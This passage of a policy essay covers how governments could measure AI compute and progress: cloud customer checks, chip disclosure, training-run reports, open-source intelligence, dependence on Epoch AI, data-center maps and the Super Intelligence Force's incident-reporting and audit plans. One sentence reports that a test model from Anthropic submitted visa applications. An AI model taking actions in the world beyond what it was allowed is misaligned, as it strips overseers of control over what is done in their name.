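Cloud companies already know who pays them, so a government may be able to find out the number of rented chips by asking them. Zakaria wants a "know your customer" rule, under which cloud providers would have to identify their customers, much as banks do. He also wants to require Nvidia to tell the government who uses its chips at foreign cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Both rules would give officials sensitive business information, and he wants lawmakers to limit the loss of privacy and the legal risk to providers.

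The United States briefly had something similar for training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, called for reports on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's training would have exceeded that threshold about fivefold. President Trump rescinded the order. In its AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; copy in the AGORA policy database), his White House says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

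| Proposal | What the government would learn | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Which foreign companies rent chips | The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024; the Commerce Department had not put it into force when Zakaria wrote in 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Possibly how Chinese companies use controlled chips from a distance | A bill that Congress had not passed when Zakaria wrote |
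| Disclosure by Nvidia | Who uses its chips at foreign cloud companies | A suggestion by Zakaria |
| Reports on large training runs | Which companies are training very large models | The order behind them no longer applies, and the government never adopted a 2024 proposal to make them regular |

The duties on model developers in state laws and pending federal bills mostly concern safety plans and incidents, so they don't replace the training reports.

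The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricting remote access could make rented chips harder to count. While renting was legal, a Chinese company had little reason to hide its identity from its cloud provider. Now it may rent through a front company, and the provider's records would then show the wrong customer. Requiring providers to disclose those records would have revealed more before the rule than it would now.

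Disclosure is still probably the cheaper way to learn about most rented chips. If customer checks cut the interval for rented chips to a third of its current width, the interval for China's total would shrink by 23%. Smuggled chips would then account for 73% of the remaining variance, so an agency could aim its informants and intercepts at smuggling.

Whether to collect information secretly also depends on jurisdiction. The US government can require reports from OpenAI, and its intelligence agencies mostly can't spy on the company. DeepSeek is open to US spying but can't be required to report. Cloud companies in Singapore or Malaysia fall in between, because the US might make disclosure a condition of selling them American chips.

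### Letting outsiders test official findings

Intelligence agencies can also release information to the public. SCSP cites the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when American agencies quickly declassified what they knew about Moscow's plans. It credits this with countering Russian disinformation and making it harder for Russia to stage a pretext. The invasion then proved the agencies right. Claims about AI companies can seldom be tested so clearly, so a useful release would include something outsiders can check, such as a site, a date or a number of chips.

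SCSP suggests that governments use machine learning to sort and connect open data that supports an official claim, so that they can make their case without exposing a source. But the agency making the claim would choose the data, so analysts would need the full dataset, including any evidence against the claim, to test it properly.

An agency could also help trackers without revealing the true values it has collected. Suppose a tracker publishes 90% intervals for 20 quantities, and an agency that knows the true values announces only that 15 of them fell inside their intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated, there would be about a 4% chance of 15 or fewer hits, so the tracker would have good reason to widen them. The announcement would not identify the five misses, but foreign companies would learn from it that the agency knew a lot about them.

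Publishing a method can help its targets defeat it. SCSP warns that foreign targets change web addresses, restrict access or remove material once they learn how researchers use it. DeepSeek could respond to DePue's fingerprint test by starting its next model from random numbers generated in a different way. An agency that had been using the same test secretly would then lose it too. The public would still gain the earlier findings, and outsiders can rarely know whether an agency had the method first.

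### Proposals for an open-source intelligence body

Like Zegart, SCSP wants a dedicated body for open-source intelligence, but it says the body's place in government matters less than what it can do. The body should have a voice among the intelligence agencies, a clear mission to collect and process information, and staff both with and without security clearances. It should also be the government's main channel for buying commercial data, some of which describes Americans and needs careful handling.

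Staff without clearances could be especially useful for tracking Chinese AI because, according to SCSP, current security practices keep many qualified people who have lived in China out of intelligence work. But some Chinese sites require a real name, a local phone number or an official identity number. SCSP thinks collecting from these sites increasingly requires professional methods, which an ordinary nonprofit might be unable or unwilling to use.

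SCSP traces calls for an effective open-source intelligence body back to the Cold War and cites a 2005 commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, which found that no such body existed. The United States had a service that monitored foreign broadcasts, followed by an Open Source Center and then an Open Source Enterprise, but SCSP says the collection and use of open sources declined over that period.

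Supporters often cite a long-standing estimate by intelligence experts that agencies can get more than 80% of the information they need from public or commercial sources. The figure covers military operations and public diplomacy as well as intelligence, and it gives little indication of how useful the remaining information is. An agency could collect a thousand public documents about a Chinese developer and still need a private message to learn when its next training run starts.

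### Depending on a few nonprofits

Governments already rely on public trackers. Federal Reserve staff, Zakaria and the researchers who estimated how many chips a hidden cluster could contain all used Epoch AI's chip data. An error in that data would affect all three, and their agreement could be mistaken for independent confirmation. This dependence is riskier because one philanthropic funder provides most of the donations Epoch AI lists and could change its priorities.

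If a tracker closed, officials might have to rely on the companies it had measured, because the government doesn't have much expertise of its own. CNAS (2025) found that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, that the government was trying to catch up, and that information sharing between the two was voluntary.

A second tracker would be an inexpensive safeguard, judging by the size of the grant for Epoch AI's data-center database. A government could pay a different group to estimate a sample of the same sites without seeing Epoch AI's figures, then compare the results. The government would need to guarantee that the group could publish the results, because the press has reported that publication of CAISI's assessments had been blocked.

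### Do data-center maps help adversaries?

In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memo directing agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). China's intelligence agencies probably learn little from public maps of the largest of these data centers, because China has its own satellites and American permits and newspaper reports are public.

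A map is more useful to a small group planning sabotage, which may not have the skill to find sites itself. Tenant names and equipment layouts probably help an attacker more than an address does. Trackers could keep publishing each site's power and compute while leaving out the exact positions of substations and generators, though this would make the estimates harder to check. The public would lose little without those positions but a lot without the compute figures, because nobody else publishes as complete a set for free.

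Public maps may also help foreign governments hide their own sites. A Chinese official can learn from Epoch AI's methodology that spinning fans show when a building is running. Agencies therefore have reason to look for other signs, such as heat or power use, and to keep secret the ones that work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Clayton therefore has a say over both secret collection and asking companies to disclose, the two ways to fill a gap.

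The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the deadline is 12 February 2027. The report to Trump is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Trump's science advisers will also study the risks, including how well developers can control their models. David Sacks will lead that study (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

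The task force's statements about monitoring mostly concern incidents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is working on a system for AI companies to give the government "early warnings" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. According to Stan, the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

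The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but Hindustan Times reports that the charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, has said the government won't just wait for companies to say they have done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he describes a system in which independent auditors report to company boards and officials can check the results.

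On 3 December, the task force agreed on deadlines with the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors might learn a lot about unreleased models, but the reported terms don't require them to publish what they learn or share it with the government.

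Officials would not learn from any of these measures how many chips China rents, how large the latest training run was, or how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Incident reports give only indirect evidence of progress, for example when an agent breaks into a system that its developer thought it couldn't break into. The task force could get much better evidence by adding a few numbers, such as the computation used in each company's largest training run, to the reports it is already asking for.

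Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubt that the task force will produce lasting protections. Trahan objects that Congress has not authorized it. The lack of authorization is a particular problem for tracking, because estimating how fast AI is improving requires comparable figures over several years, and the White House set up the task force for 120 days.
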